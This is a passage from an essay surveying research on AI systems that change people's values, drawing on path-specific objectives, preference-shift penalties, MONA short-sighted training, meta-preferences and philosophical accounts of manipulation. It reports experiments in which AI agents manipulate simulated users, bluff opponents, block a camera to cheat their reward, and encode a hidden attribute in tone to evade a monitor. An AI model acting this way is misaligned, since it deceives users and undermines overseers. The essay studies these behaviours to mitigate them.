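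Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent can take a long route or a short one, but someone is standing in the way on the short route, next to a river.

| Action | If the person is in the way | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
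| Push the person | Person lands in the river, reward 0 | Reward 0 |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short way and earns 10. The path-specific objective treats the person's position as delicate and computes the reward as though they were still standing there. Pushing them and then taking the short way scores 0, while the long way scores 1. An agent with this objective therefore takes the long way and earns a real reward of 1.

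In this case, designers could have added a penalty of 11 for pushing, which would lower the score of the ordinary agent's plan to −1. Path-specific objectives are for cases where nobody knows what penalty to set.

However, the agent doesn't protect the person. If they fall into the river for some other reason, the agent makes its next decision from there and takes the short way for a reward of 10. Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that made a random move 10% of the time. It sometimes knocked the person in by accident and then took advantage, which raised its average reward to 1.43. They think it is often desirable for an agent to adapt to changes in this way. Applied to values, this means the AI serves people as they are now, which avoids reward lock-in. But if something else had turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, the AI would go on showing him conspiracy theories.

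The objective also leaves intact the AI's knowledge of how it affects people. Cutting the path removes only the reward for using that knowledge. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that still perform nearly as well as possible when single parts of their environment change. Under some technical conditions, such an agent must contain an approximate causal model of whatever affects its reward. An assistant that adapts well to many kinds of people may therefore learn how its questions change them.

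### A simulated recommender

The early tests of these ideas used simulated recommender systems, not chatbots. Farquhar and colleagues borrowed a simulation by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike with ten types of user and ten types of article. A group of small neural networks chose articles and earned a point for each click. Users who clicked came back more often, and all users grew more interested in whatever topics they saw. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replaced the worst. This gave the group a long-term incentive to make users more predictable, because networks with more predictable users scored higher and were copied.

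Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate, but not their loyalty, because they thought it was acceptable for a recommender to win people back by serving them well. They then changed the score used to choose which networks to copy, so that it counted clicks as though users' interests had followed one of three default courses: staying fixed, moving slightly towards each user's favourite topic, or developing under random recommendations.

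Over 100 runs, all three versions reduced the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. The version based on random recommendations did slightly better than the others. But none of them stopped the drift. Interests drifted somewhat even with completely random recommendations, because these users came to like whatever they saw. An accurate recommender increased the drift by repeatedly showing people the same topics, whether or not it had any incentive to change their interests.

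### Influence without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues call a state stable if actions that aren't aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. Removing an AI's incentive to change a state makes the AI safe only if the state is stable. They suggest that political beliefs might be stable because most people can think for themselves and many influences pull them in different directions, but they admit that stability is hard to prove.

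Training an AI to have no incentive to change people's values seems poorly suited to protecting values that people construct as they answer questions. In the survey about communist reporters, the order of the questions changed the results even though the interviewers had nothing to gain from either answer. If the nurse's priorities depend on which question comes first, an assistant with no incentive to influence them will still settle them by asking one question before the other.

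Accidental influence may be less dangerous than incentivised influence, because accidents are more likely to push different people in different directions, though this isn't guaranteed. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a case where the content people find most interesting, given what they already believe, also happens to radicalise them. A recommender that aimed only to interest people would then radicalise them systematically.

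Stability also depends on how people respond. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a user whose opinion can lie anywhere between −1 and +1. The user starts at −1, and the platform keeps recommending articles at +1. If the user always clicks, their opinion settles at

η × (−1) + (1 − η) × (+1),

where η is the weight of their original opinion. If η is 0.4, they end up at +0.2 and have changed sides. A user who gradually spends less time on the platform drifts back to −1. This is reassuring about people who start with an opinion of their own, as everyone in the model does. The nurse may have no earlier ranking of her career and her mother to drift back to.

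### Penalising the change itself

If removing the incentive isn't enough, designers can penalise changes in people's preferences, whatever causes them. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue that before companies release a new recommender, they should predict how it would shift users' preferences. They train a model on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. The model infers how preferences changed and can then simulate how they would change under a new recommender.

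The designers compare these predictions with "safe shifts", which are changes they trust not to be especially harmful. Carroll and colleagues use two crude examples: no change at all, and the change that would happen under random recommendations, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. They train the new system on the sum of three scores, which measure how engaging its recommendations are by the user's current preferences, by their initial ones, and by those they would have had under random recommendations. The system therefore scores lower when users like its recommendations only because it has changed their preferences.

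They tested this on simulated users whose choices were more predictable when they held some preferences than when they held others. The figures below are for recommenders trained to maximise their long-term score.

| Preferences used to judge the recommendations | Ordinary training | Penalised training |
|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
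| Those they would have had under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary recommender drove users into one of the predictable regions, where they were very engaged by things their original selves would have found worthless. The penalised recommender kept them much closer to where they started. Its total across the three scores was about 16, compared with about 6 for the ordinary one, which is unsurprising because it had trained on this total. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30%, which a company that depends on engagement might not accept.

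They also designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate, and they caution that real users are more complicated. The experiment shows that the penalty can work where the problem exists, but it provides little evidence about how large the problem is on real platforms.

A penalty on all change limits accidental drift, but it also discourages teaching. Byrnes makes this objection to any method that limits an AI's impact. Kanwal and Tran propose a more permissive version, bounded influence, which limits how far a system may move someone's preferences from a baseline, both in a single step and in total over time. This allows some learning. But it limits only the amount of change, not its direction, so the nurse's assistant could use all the change it is permitted to make her easier to please.

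### What she would have valued otherwise

Path-specific objectives and penalties both require an estimate of how people's values would have developed if the AI had acted differently. Experiments generally can't provide all of that estimate. Suppose the designers want to know how the nurse would rate advice based on everything the career question brings out if she had the priorities that the question about her mother would have given her. They could ask half of a large group of nurses one question first and half the other. But each half would rate its advice by the priorities its own question had produced, so no nurse would rate advice based on one question by the priorities produced by the other, as the score requires.

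Farquhar and colleagues draw on an earlier mathematical result to show that this problem is general once effects last beyond a single time step. More data doesn't solve it. Designers can set a person's values by hand in a simulation and see the result, but with real people they have to rely on assumptions about how values and other effects combine.

An estimate of a person's values doesn't have to be accurate to remove the AI's incentive to change them, as long as the AI's actions can't affect the estimate. In the recommender simulation, even the crude assumption that values never change worked about as well as the alternatives. But a wrong estimate can make the AI less helpful, because training may score it by values the person would never have had.

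Choosing the default is harder, because it brings back the question of which baseline to use. Farquhar and colleagues recommend imagining what would happen under a trustworthy policy, but someone has to decide which policy deserves trust. A random choice of articles is a recognisable default for a recommender, but the equivalent for an adviser is much less clear. The nurse's assistant might stay silent, ask questions at random or follow a standard script, and the nurse might end up with different priorities in each case. None of these defaults would give the assistant an incentive to change her, but the designers' choice among them would determine which future version of her it plans its help around.

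Carroll and colleagues say they would ideally replace random recommendations with the preferences people would develop if they could take in all the available content and fully control how their preferences evolved. They set this aside because nobody could ever collect such data. The idea also resembles the standard of ideal reflection and, like that standard, may not have a single answer.

### Short-sighted training for language models

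Later work has tested a related idea on language models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training an AI on the immediate reward for each step and ignoring the rewards that come later. A system trained this way might be too short-sighted to be useful, so an overseer adds a second score for how useful the step seems for the future:

score of a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

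The AI can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that the overseer understands and approves of. In the causal influence diagram, no path leads from the present step through later situations to the AI's score, so the AI has no incentive to set up those situations in its favour. It does have an incentive to influence the overseer's approval, for example by making a bad step look promising. The paper notes that an older proposal, to score recommenders by a frozen model of each user's preferences, is a special case of this method.

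One experiment comes fairly close to the nurse's situation. A version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had to rewrite loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, and accept or reject each one from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey the nationality through its tone. It described one Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but presented the same figures as a cause for concern when the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English". With the short-sighted method, changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions.

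The hidden signal lay in what was emphasized, much like an assistant's choice of which true things to mention to the nurse. But it steered a decision made by the same model, so the experiment did not involve anyone's values.

The incentive can easily return. In one variation, the researchers based the overseer's approval on what a frozen decision-making model did after reading the rewritten application, and the trained model soon learned to steer that decision through its tone. By the same logic, an overseer of the nurse's assistant should judge a question by whether it seems likely to help her think. If the overseer instead waited to see how satisfied she became and then approved the questions that led there, the assistant would again have a reason to change her.

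Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested an imperfect overseer. In this small simulated world, an agent should push one box into a hole, but it can block a camera and get rewarded for two. In the original researchers' stored results, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of runs. Short-sighted training with a perfect overseer led to no cheating, and the agent did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. In the best run, the agent still never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have needed more practice.

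Short-sighted training doesn't help with influence that is rewarded immediately, just as it doesn't help with clickbait. The *MONA* paper says its method cannot fix sycophancy, because a flattering answer is rewarded in a single step. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated therapy chats also had no later reward to plan for, because each chat was one turn long. If one well-chosen remark can settle the nurse's priorities and please her immediately, the assistant will learn to make that remark.

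The method can also make an AI less capable, because the AI won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognize as good. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the AI systems of that time and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

### Advisers with no stake in the outcome

Removing an AI's reward for influencing people can also remove its reward for teaching them. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested path-specific objectives in two small games. In one, a player who is secretly weak or strong either defends or retreats, and an opponent who sees that move decides whether to attack. With ordinary training, the weak player learned to bluff by defending. With a path-specific objective, which gave the player no credit for affecting the opponent's decision, it learned to retreat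 honestly.

In the other game, one player sees a number and sends a signal, and a partner bets on the number. The signaller usually gains when the partner bets correctly, but in a tenth of cases it gains more from a particular wrong bet. The signal affects the signaller's reward only through the partner's bet. When that path was cut, the signaller learned nothing, not even to report the number truthfully.

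Sahbane and colleagues got better results by checking each candidate strategy for deception and keeping the most successful honest one. The signaller then learned to tell the truth every time. But this check compares the partner's belief with the actual number, and there may be no correct set of priorities to compare the nurse's with.

Byrnes raises a similar objection in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He considers an AI that provides relevant information but doesn't aim to make people want anything in particular. He thinks this matches ordinary intuitions about manipulation quite well. But he expects the most important use of advanced AI to be discovering surprising truths and explaining them, and he doubts that anyone can explain something difficult without caring whether the listener understands it. A good explainer notices where people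 are confused and plans how to correct the confusion. This steers people towards a particular state of mind, and because beliefs and desires are entangled, it steers their desires too.

A causal influence diagram can help with part of this problem by separating the assistant's effect on the nurse's understanding from its effect on her values. The designers could reward the assistant for what she comes to understand, while scoring the result as though her values had developed as they would have by default. The assistant would then gain from explaining the new job's pension clearly, but not from any resulting change in her priorities or from the choice she made.

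This works best for facts that people can learn without much change in what they care about. It works less well for someone who learns how pigs live and starts to care in the same moment, because the designers would have to decide how much of that change was understanding. They would also have to choose which facts the nurse needs to understand. If they tested her only on the pension, an assistant that explained it perfectly would get full marks even if it never mentioned her mother's health.

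### Changing the AI's goals as a test

In *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, Stuart Armstrong suggests a way to detect manipulation without defining it. He proposes that if an AI is learning values honestly, small changes to the values it started with should have little effect on the values people end up with. If the effect is large, the AI is probably steering people.

An AI that must satisfy whatever goal a person agrees to gains by steering people towards the goal that is easiest to score highly on, just as the child gains by asking the parent who is sure to say "banker". Designers can change which goal that is by giving some goals more points than others. This makes no difference to which goal the AI ends up serving if it can't influence what people choose, but if it can, it will steer them towards whichever goal now earns it the most points.

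In the nurse's case, the assistant earned 8 points if she came to put her career first and 5 if she came to put her mother first. The designers could train a second version that earns double for satisfying nurses who put their mothers first, which makes the scores 8 and 10. They could then try both versions on similar groups of nurses, perhaps starting with simulated ones. If most nurses put their careers first after using the original and their mothers first after using the new version, the assistant would be choosing their values for them. The designers could find this out without knowing what any nurse truly valued.

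Armstrong found a serious flaw in his own test. An AI might change people so that they agree to anything it suggests. This would be useful for a wide range of goals, so AIs with quite different goals would all do it. People would then end up much the same whichever AI they had, and the test would not detect the problem.

A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested testing whether the result depends on the person in the conversation. Adding that test might catch influence that turns people into yes-men, because yes-men are all alike. Influence that serves no goal could still pass both tests. Suppose every version of the assistant opened with the same question about careers, and this made each nurse somewhat more ambitious than she would otherwise have been. The nurses would still differ from one another, and changing the assistant's goals would make no difference.

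## Can people's own wishes about how they change settle the matter?

A nurse who becomes more ambitious because of an assistant's opening question would probably welcome the change if she had long wished for more drive, but not if she had been trying to care less about her career. This suggests judging influence by people's meta-preferences, meaning their own wishes about how they change. On this view, an influence on someone's values is legitimate if it fits those wishes. The idea draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between wanting something and wanting to want it.

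Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue for this approach. They object that path-specific objectives and penalties on preference change ignore whether users like the way content changes them. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out on the cooking. If a recommender's cookery videos gradually gave this person a taste for mushrooms, the change would be welcome, but the same videos could have the same effect on someone who didn't want to change. The causal influence diagram would be identical in both cases, so Ashton and Franklin conclude that designers can only tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones by learning about users' meta-preferences.

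This also gives a plausible answer to the puzzle about Bob and Diana, whose cases have the same numbers. Diana may wish she were someone who exercises, but Bob probably never wished to become a conspiracy theorist.

Whether a change is welcome depends almost by definition on what the person would welcome, but a welcome change isn't necessarily legitimate. An assistant could help the nurse care less about money, as she wished, by lying to her about how miserable rich people are. Ashton and Franklin deal with such cases by also counting people's wishes about the method, which they call preference-change preferences. They think people generally like to change through learning and experience, and define manipulation as a deliberate change that someone else makes without permission.

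These wishes can conflict. If the nurse also doesn't want software to influence how much she cares about money, an assistant can't help her care less about it without going against that wish. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. Someone with a vague feeling that they ought to like opera can reasonably go on listening to pop.

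Meta-preferences could also help choose between different kinds of ideal reflection. Franklin and colleagues point out that the usual conditions, such as full information and plenty of time, reflect a view about which preferences should count. Some people feel that their true preferences come out in emotional moments. If the nurse trusts what she feels at her mother's kitchen table more than any list of pros and cons, she herself gives designers a reason to use a procedure that respects this.

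Today's recommenders collect little information about how users want to change. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) reproduces a simplified formula for ranking posts on social media. It multiplies the probability that the user will like a post by 1, the probability that they will comment on it by 3 and the probability that they will share it by 10, and subtracts points for things like clickbait. It doesn't record whether users want to be people who share such posts. Someone who is trying to stop arguing about politics online, but keeps sharing posts that make them angry, will see more of them. Ashton and Franklin suggest that recommenders could tell users what they have inferred, such as a taste for 1970s musicals, and let them disown it.

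### Meta-preferences as limits on an AI

Kanwal and Tran turn meta-preferences, people's wishes about how they themselves change, into limits on how an AI may change them. In their proposal, Constructive Alignment, the AI tries to improve a person's well-being, which it can only estimate, and must use policies that satisfy certain constraints.

One constraint, inner coherence, limits the conflict between someone's momentary wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values:

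J_coh = Σ γᵗ · D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε_coh, summed over times t = 0 to T

D_coh measures how much these layers conflict over what to do, given the person's preferences θₜ and situation sₜ at time t. The factor γ is at most 1, and a value below 1 gives later conflict less weight. ε_coh is the most conflict the designers allow.

Someone who hardly sees their family because they work long hours to support them has a high D_coh. An AI could lower it by helping them find a job with shorter hours or by making them care less about their family. Kanwal and Tran have the first remedy in mind, since they suggest revising practical goals to fit deeper commitments, but both count as improvements under the formula. D_coh may also not capture the nurse's problem at all, because it only measures conflict between layers, and her career and her loyalty to her mother could both be long-term commitments.

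Reflective endorsement requires that the person approve, at the end, of how things went:

J_refl = D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

Here τ is the whole course of events and θ_T is the person's preferences at the final time T. D_refl is high if some readily available alternative would have been better by those preferences. ε_refl is how much dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate.

Kanwal and Tran propose three more constraints:

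- **Bounded influence** is their cap on the size and speed of preference change. Its baseline depends on the setting, and for an AI tutor it might be the effect of a human tutor.
- **Epistemic integrity** forbids the AI from making people's factual errors worse, on average, where those errors affect what they want. Moral disagreements don't count as errors.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty** requires the AI to keep more of the person's options open the less sure it is about what they want. This includes their ability to change their mind.

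### Approval from the person the AI has shaped

Reflective endorsement relies on the judgement of someone the AI may have changed. Suppose the AI shows Bob conspiracy theories for three steps. He ends up as a believer who wouldn't change anything, so D_refl is zero. If the AI leaves him alone instead, he stays as he was and is glad of it, so D_refl is again zero. The constraint therefore allows both policies. An AI that estimated Bob's well-being from his ratings at each step would choose the conspiracy theories, because they earn the higher total.

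A constraint of epistemic integrity would probably protect Bob, because conspiracy theories give him false beliefs. But the informant at the gambling machines could satisfy it, since none of the player's beliefs became less accurate.

The nurse's assistant might satisfy nearly all the constraints whichever question it asked first. It tells her nothing false, it may shift her priorities only a little, and she is content with the result. Empowerment under uncertainty might require it to keep both options open for a while, but she has to answer the other hospital eventually.

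Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could instead look for endorsement over time, for example by asking the nurse again several months after she stopped using the assistant. This would reveal effects that fade, but if the change lasted, she would still be judging it by the values it had altered.

The constraints also come from Kanwal and Tran rather than from the person's own wishes, and the two say other choices are possible. The limit on speed could prevent an AI from helping someone change their whole outlook within a month, even if that person asked for it. Constructive Alignment is therefore closer to a set of rules for designers than to the idea that people's own wishes should decide.

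### Wishes about change can change too

Brown imagines a frustrated lawyer who went into law to please her parents. A colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer. Thinking about this leads her to want to be a painter, and eventually to endorse that desire on reflection. Brown accepts that the conversation in a sense constructed it. An assistant's questions could do the same, so the nurse's meta-preferences may be as unsettled in advance as her priorities.

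Ashton and Franklin reply that meta-preferences, though changeable, are more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, whereas a chronic illness might change both. This is reasonable for passing temptations, but an AI that talks to someone every day for months is a stronger influence than a restaurant. If the AI may make any change that the person's meta-preferences permit, it also has an incentive to alter those meta-preferences, because changing just one could allow many other changes. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge this loophole and say that nobody knows how easy it would be to exploit.

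Stuart Armstrong has discussed a particularly risky meta-preference, the wish to believe any long theory that sounds convincing. Anyone who instilled that wish in a person could change almost anything else about them with their permission. Armstrong thought the wish might cancel itself out, because many incompatible theories can sound convincing. That would help only if the person heard several of them, and an AI could present just one.

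One could require that changes to meta-preferences fit still higher-level wishes. People do have a few of these. Franklin and colleagues, for example, treat the desire for consistency in one's ethics as a preference about meta-preferences. But the same question arises at each level, and most people soon run out of views. Changes to a person's highest-level wishes can't be checked against anything higher.

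Designers could stop this regress by recording people's meta-preferences before they first use the AI and holding the AI to them. The AI couldn't then tamper with the standard, but this is reward lock-in applied to meta-preferences. If someone wished as a teenager never to become like their parents, the AI would still have to follow that wish when they were forty.

A better reply is that people also check their wishes against their other concerns, not only against higher wishes. The lawyer can ask whether wanting to be a painter fits with how she likes to spend her days, what she admires in other people and what she can bear to give up. An AI would have to change many of these things at once to make a planted wish look natural. This check offers real protection to someone with many settled concerns, but less to the nurse, because either ranking of her career and her mother might fit well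 with everything else she cares about.

Armstrong faced a related problem when he proposed combining each person's preferences and meta-preferences into a single utility function for an AI to serve. He expected people to reject the result simply because a machine had told them what they wanted. He suggested involving them in the process. Although the scheme was based on people's own wishes, he also raised the possibility that the AI might subtly manipulate them into accepting the result, if its designers were confident that it was safe. A commenter objected that people who found out would rebel more and trust the AI less.

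### Wishes that look like mistakes

Armstrong describes a religious believer whose faith he assumes is mistaken. The believer wants to keep their faith and avoids sceptical arguments, but feels sure that their deity would protect them from doubt if they looked into those arguments. They would probably say no if asked whether they want to doubt their deity, but yes if asked whether they want to learn the truth. So the meta-preference an AI learns about depends on how the question is worded.

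An assistant could handle this request tactfully by not raising sceptical arguments unasked, but answering honestly if the believer asks. Many people would find that acceptable. But Bob might make the same request in the same words once he believes in conspiracy theories, and his wish to avoid contrary evidence could come from the system that now has to respect it.

Other meta-preferences look terrible. One critic of Armstrong's scheme worried that an AI that served each person's own meta-preferences could lock in serious moral errors, if there are moral truths. The critic worried less about people who reflect as carefully as the philosopher William MacAskill, but thought many people's meta-preferences were much worse. Armstrong replied that in those cases he would give more weight to people's ordinary preferences, and that he was working on how to handle meta-preferences that people hold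 confidently but out of ignorance. He also accepted that his method would give a bigoted person a bigoted utility function.

Armstrong's reply reduces the problem, but it requires someone to judge which meta-preferences are bad enough to discount, so people's own wishes no longer settle the matter.

The objection does less damage if meta-preferences are used only to test whether a change is legitimate, because a legitimate change can still be a change for the worse. If a man asks an AI to help him hate foreigners more, it should refuse because of what he might do to them, whether or not helping him would count as manipulation. A harder case is a woman who was brought up to believe she should have no ambitions of her own, and who asks an AI to make her more obedient. She wants the change and would bear most of the harm herself. Kanwal and Tran accept that intervention may be necessary when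 the existing course of someone's preferences reflects discrimination or addiction. Intervening might help her, but it would override her own wishes about how she changes.

### Agreeing before, during or after

A person can approve of a change at different times, and each has its own weakness.

| When the person agrees | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In advance | The AI may not have influenced them yet | They may not foresee what the change will be like |
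| At the time | They know more about what they are agreeing to and can still refuse | Earlier influence may have shaped the answer |
| Afterwards | They know what the change was like | The change may have produced the approval |

Alice consented in advance when she told her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food. Advance consent works best for methods and for changes that people understand well. It works less well for experiences like parenthood, which people can't fully imagine beforehand.

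Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender that could predict how an item would change a user's preferences should ask for consent before showing it. They compare this to film ratings, which warn people about a film's content but not about how it will affect them. The prediction is the hard part, and a thousand videos may have a large effect even if a single one has almost none. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) discusses a simpler rule, that an assistant should ask permission before it acts for someone in a new way. A user can easily say yes or no to a new action, but there may be no obvious moment to ask about a gradual shift in priorities.

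According to *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), surface consent isn't evidence of autonomy, so even a clear yes may not mean much. People don't guard against influence from a system that seems caring or expert, and after long use they may stop working out their own reasons or consulting people who might disagree. If the nurse had relied on her assistant for a year, its earlier suggestions could be much of the reason she agrees to the next one.

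Approval afterwards is the weakest of the three justifications for changing someone. An AI that gains from satisfied users has a reason to leave them pleased whether or not it treated them well, so their approval is weak evidence of good treatment. Their regret is stronger evidence that something went wrong, although people sometimes regret taking good advice.

These kinds of consent can also support one another. On the first evening, the nurse could tell her assistant that she wants to hear the case for each option, without a recommendation. She could also ask it to go through them twice, in opposite orders, and to tell her if her answers changed. She would then find out how much her answers depended on the order, though this would not guarantee that she reached the right answer, or that there was one.

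### What people say they want

Surveys give some idea of the wishes an AI might have to respect. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed answers from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries, including representative samples from the UK and the US. Asked to write two to five sentences telling an AI how to behave, about 18% opposed an AI that tries to influence its users.

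The survey didn't ask about influence, and most people didn't mention it, so the other 82% weren't necessarily happy to be influenced. Of the 282 who did mention it, 265 were against it, 12 were in favour and 5 had mixed views. The category also includes complaints about political or cultural bias. Some respondents wanted to make their own decisions, while others mainly wanted the AI to be neutral. Two people independently coded a sample of the answers and agreed only moderately, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

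Some respondents wanted an AI that would affect people's values. A few asked for one that encourages people to care about others, or guides them towards what is good for them and society. One wanted answers that fit their religious views, which is close to what Armstrong's believer might ask for.

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested reactions to influence more directly. It asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to judge a political campaign's plan to contact people about an issue they considered highly important. The plan was either to inform or to persuade, using either a human or an AI chatbot. In both countries, people found persuasion less acceptable than information and more threatening to their autonomy. They also found contact from an AI less acceptable and more threatening than contact from a human. However, using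 an AI chatbot didn't lower people's willingness to take part as clearly.

People in this experiment judged a description of an encounter and didn't talk to a chatbot. They may also want different things from a political campaign than from an assistant they chose. Neither study asked people how they would like their own values to change. Surveys that did ask could help developers choose a default for users who have never expressed a view, but one based on what most people want would still be wrong for some users. The nurse, for example, might be among the minority who would like an assistant to argue with them.

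## Is influence illegitimate because of the means it uses?

Even a nurse who wanted an assistant to argue with her could object if it flattered her, nagged her or chose its questions to suit the other hospital, and she could do so without knowing whether she ought to take the job. A process-based criterion judges influence by how it changes a person's values, regardless of which values result. Philosophers' theories of manipulation offer several such criteria.

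The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, revised in March 2026, sorts most definitions of manipulation by whether they treat it as bypassing a person's reason, as trickery or as pressure. It starts from tactics that people ordinarily call manipulative, such as making someone feel guilty, nagging them or making them doubt their own judgement. A good definition should cover most of these without covering ordinary advice. In the nurse's case, it also has to work when a value changes and no fact determines which value is right.

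The definitions are easier to compare in the version of her case where nurses who put their careers first give higher ratings, so training has taught the assistant to open with the question about her career. Everything it tells her is true, but she doesn't know why it opened with that question.

### Getting around a person's reason

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) questions what he takes to be the dominant view, that manipulators intentionally bypass or subvert people's rational capacities. The clearest example of bypassing is a hidden message in a film that makes viewers buy Coke without any thought, though subliminal advertising probably doesn't work like this. If manipulation had to skip deliberation, hardly any everyday tactics would count. Someone who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about it, and the nurse thinks carefully about everything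 her assistant says.

A definition of manipulation that covered all non-rational influence would be too broad. The encyclopedia's examples include graphic warnings about smoking, appeals to the Golden Rule, and dressing up for a job interview. The problem is worse for values, because a test that counted every non-rational change as illegitimate would rule out most of the ways people acquire them. The nurse didn't reason her way into loving her mother, and people come to care about music or a place largely through habit, company and feeling.

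The philosopher Massimo Renzo has a subtler version, in which manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond adequately to their reasons. This explains what is wrong with lying to the nurse about night shifts. But if her reasons don't settle whether her career or her mother comes first, she could put either first and still respond adequately to them. Renzo also counts it as manipulation to get someone to do a reasonable thing for the wrong reason, so the assistant would manipulate the nurse if it got her to take the job by making her envy a colleague. Someone would still have to say which reasons are wrong.

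### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. One of its examples is a bank that uses personal data to aim advertisements for expensive loans at people who are desperate for money.

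This definition works fairly well when values are unsettled. Researchers could find out whether the nurse knows that the opening question affects her priorities, and they would not have to decide what those priorities should be. The part about vulnerabilities does require some idea of good decision-making, but that is a weaker requirement than knowing which values are right.

AI researchers often use similar definitions, though they disagree about what has to be hidden. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) requires that the AI covertly steer the user towards an objective hidden from them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that people may not know how a system makes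 decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that it is operating. A hidden objective is a more useful criterion than a hidden mechanism, because even developers don't fully understand how their chatbots work, so almost everything a chatbot does would count as covert under the second criterion. The first would apply to the nurse's assistant if she doesn't know that it chose its question to raise its ratings.

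The standard counterexample is an open guilt trip. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* takes one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. His tactic is obvious, but it still looks like manipulation. Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator usually tried to hide the tactic and failed. They add that once people know about an influence, they can take it into account.

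That reply doesn't fit another of Klenk's cases. Zaire works in online marketing and doesn't plan to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why she sees them and does her best to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision. The advertisements influence something close to a life goal, even though she knows why she is seeing them.

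Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, a sneaky car salesman stops being a manipulator as soon as a customer sees through him. Manipulation would then depend on how alert the victim is, which might encourage governments to train the public instead of restraining the salesman. Defining manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence would avoid this problem, but it still wouldn't cover Zaire, whose advertisers hide nothing important from her.

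Carroll and colleagues suggest that people who know about an influence are persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. Zaire doesn't seem to fit either description. She never agreed to the advertisements' effect on her, but nobody forced her to do anything. Telling the nurse why the assistant starts with her career would help her resist, but it wouldn't guarantee that she could.

### Trickery

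*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks they have most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Shakespeare's Iago is the classic manipulator on this account, because he uses insinuation to make Othello jealous even though his wife is faithful.

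Noggle's account explains why the same method can be acceptable in one case and not in another, which a list of forbidden methods couldn't do. A psychologist may use conditioning to give patients desires that fit their own beliefs about what they have reason to do. Noggle calls this therapy, but conditioning people to want things they see no reason to want is manipulation.

Nagging is harder to explain, because a parent who gives in and buys a teenager a phone may have no false beliefs or inappropriate emotions, only a wish for some peace.

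Unsettled values seem to cause a bigger problem, because judging whether the assistant drew too much of the nurse's attention to her career requires knowing how much attention it deserved. Noggle considers judging this by an objective standard, the target's own standard or the influencer's, and chooses the influencer's. He compares manipulation to lying, since people lie when they assert what they don't believe, even if it turns out to be true. A recruiter who wants a commission and stirs up the nurse's ambition, despite thinking she ought to stay with her mother, is manipulating her whichever choice is right.

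This removes the need for a fact about her true values, but it doesn't count sincere influence as manipulation. Noggle accepts that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear isn't manipulating anyone, although he can still be condemned for his racism. By the same reasoning, a recruiter who honestly believed that nothing matters as much as a career could play on the nurse's feelings for months without manipulating her. A recruiter who thought neither priority was better would have no ideal to lead her away from, so pushing her either way wouldn't count as manipulation. That is a problem for the account because this recruiter might be right that neither priority is better in her case.

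### Pressure

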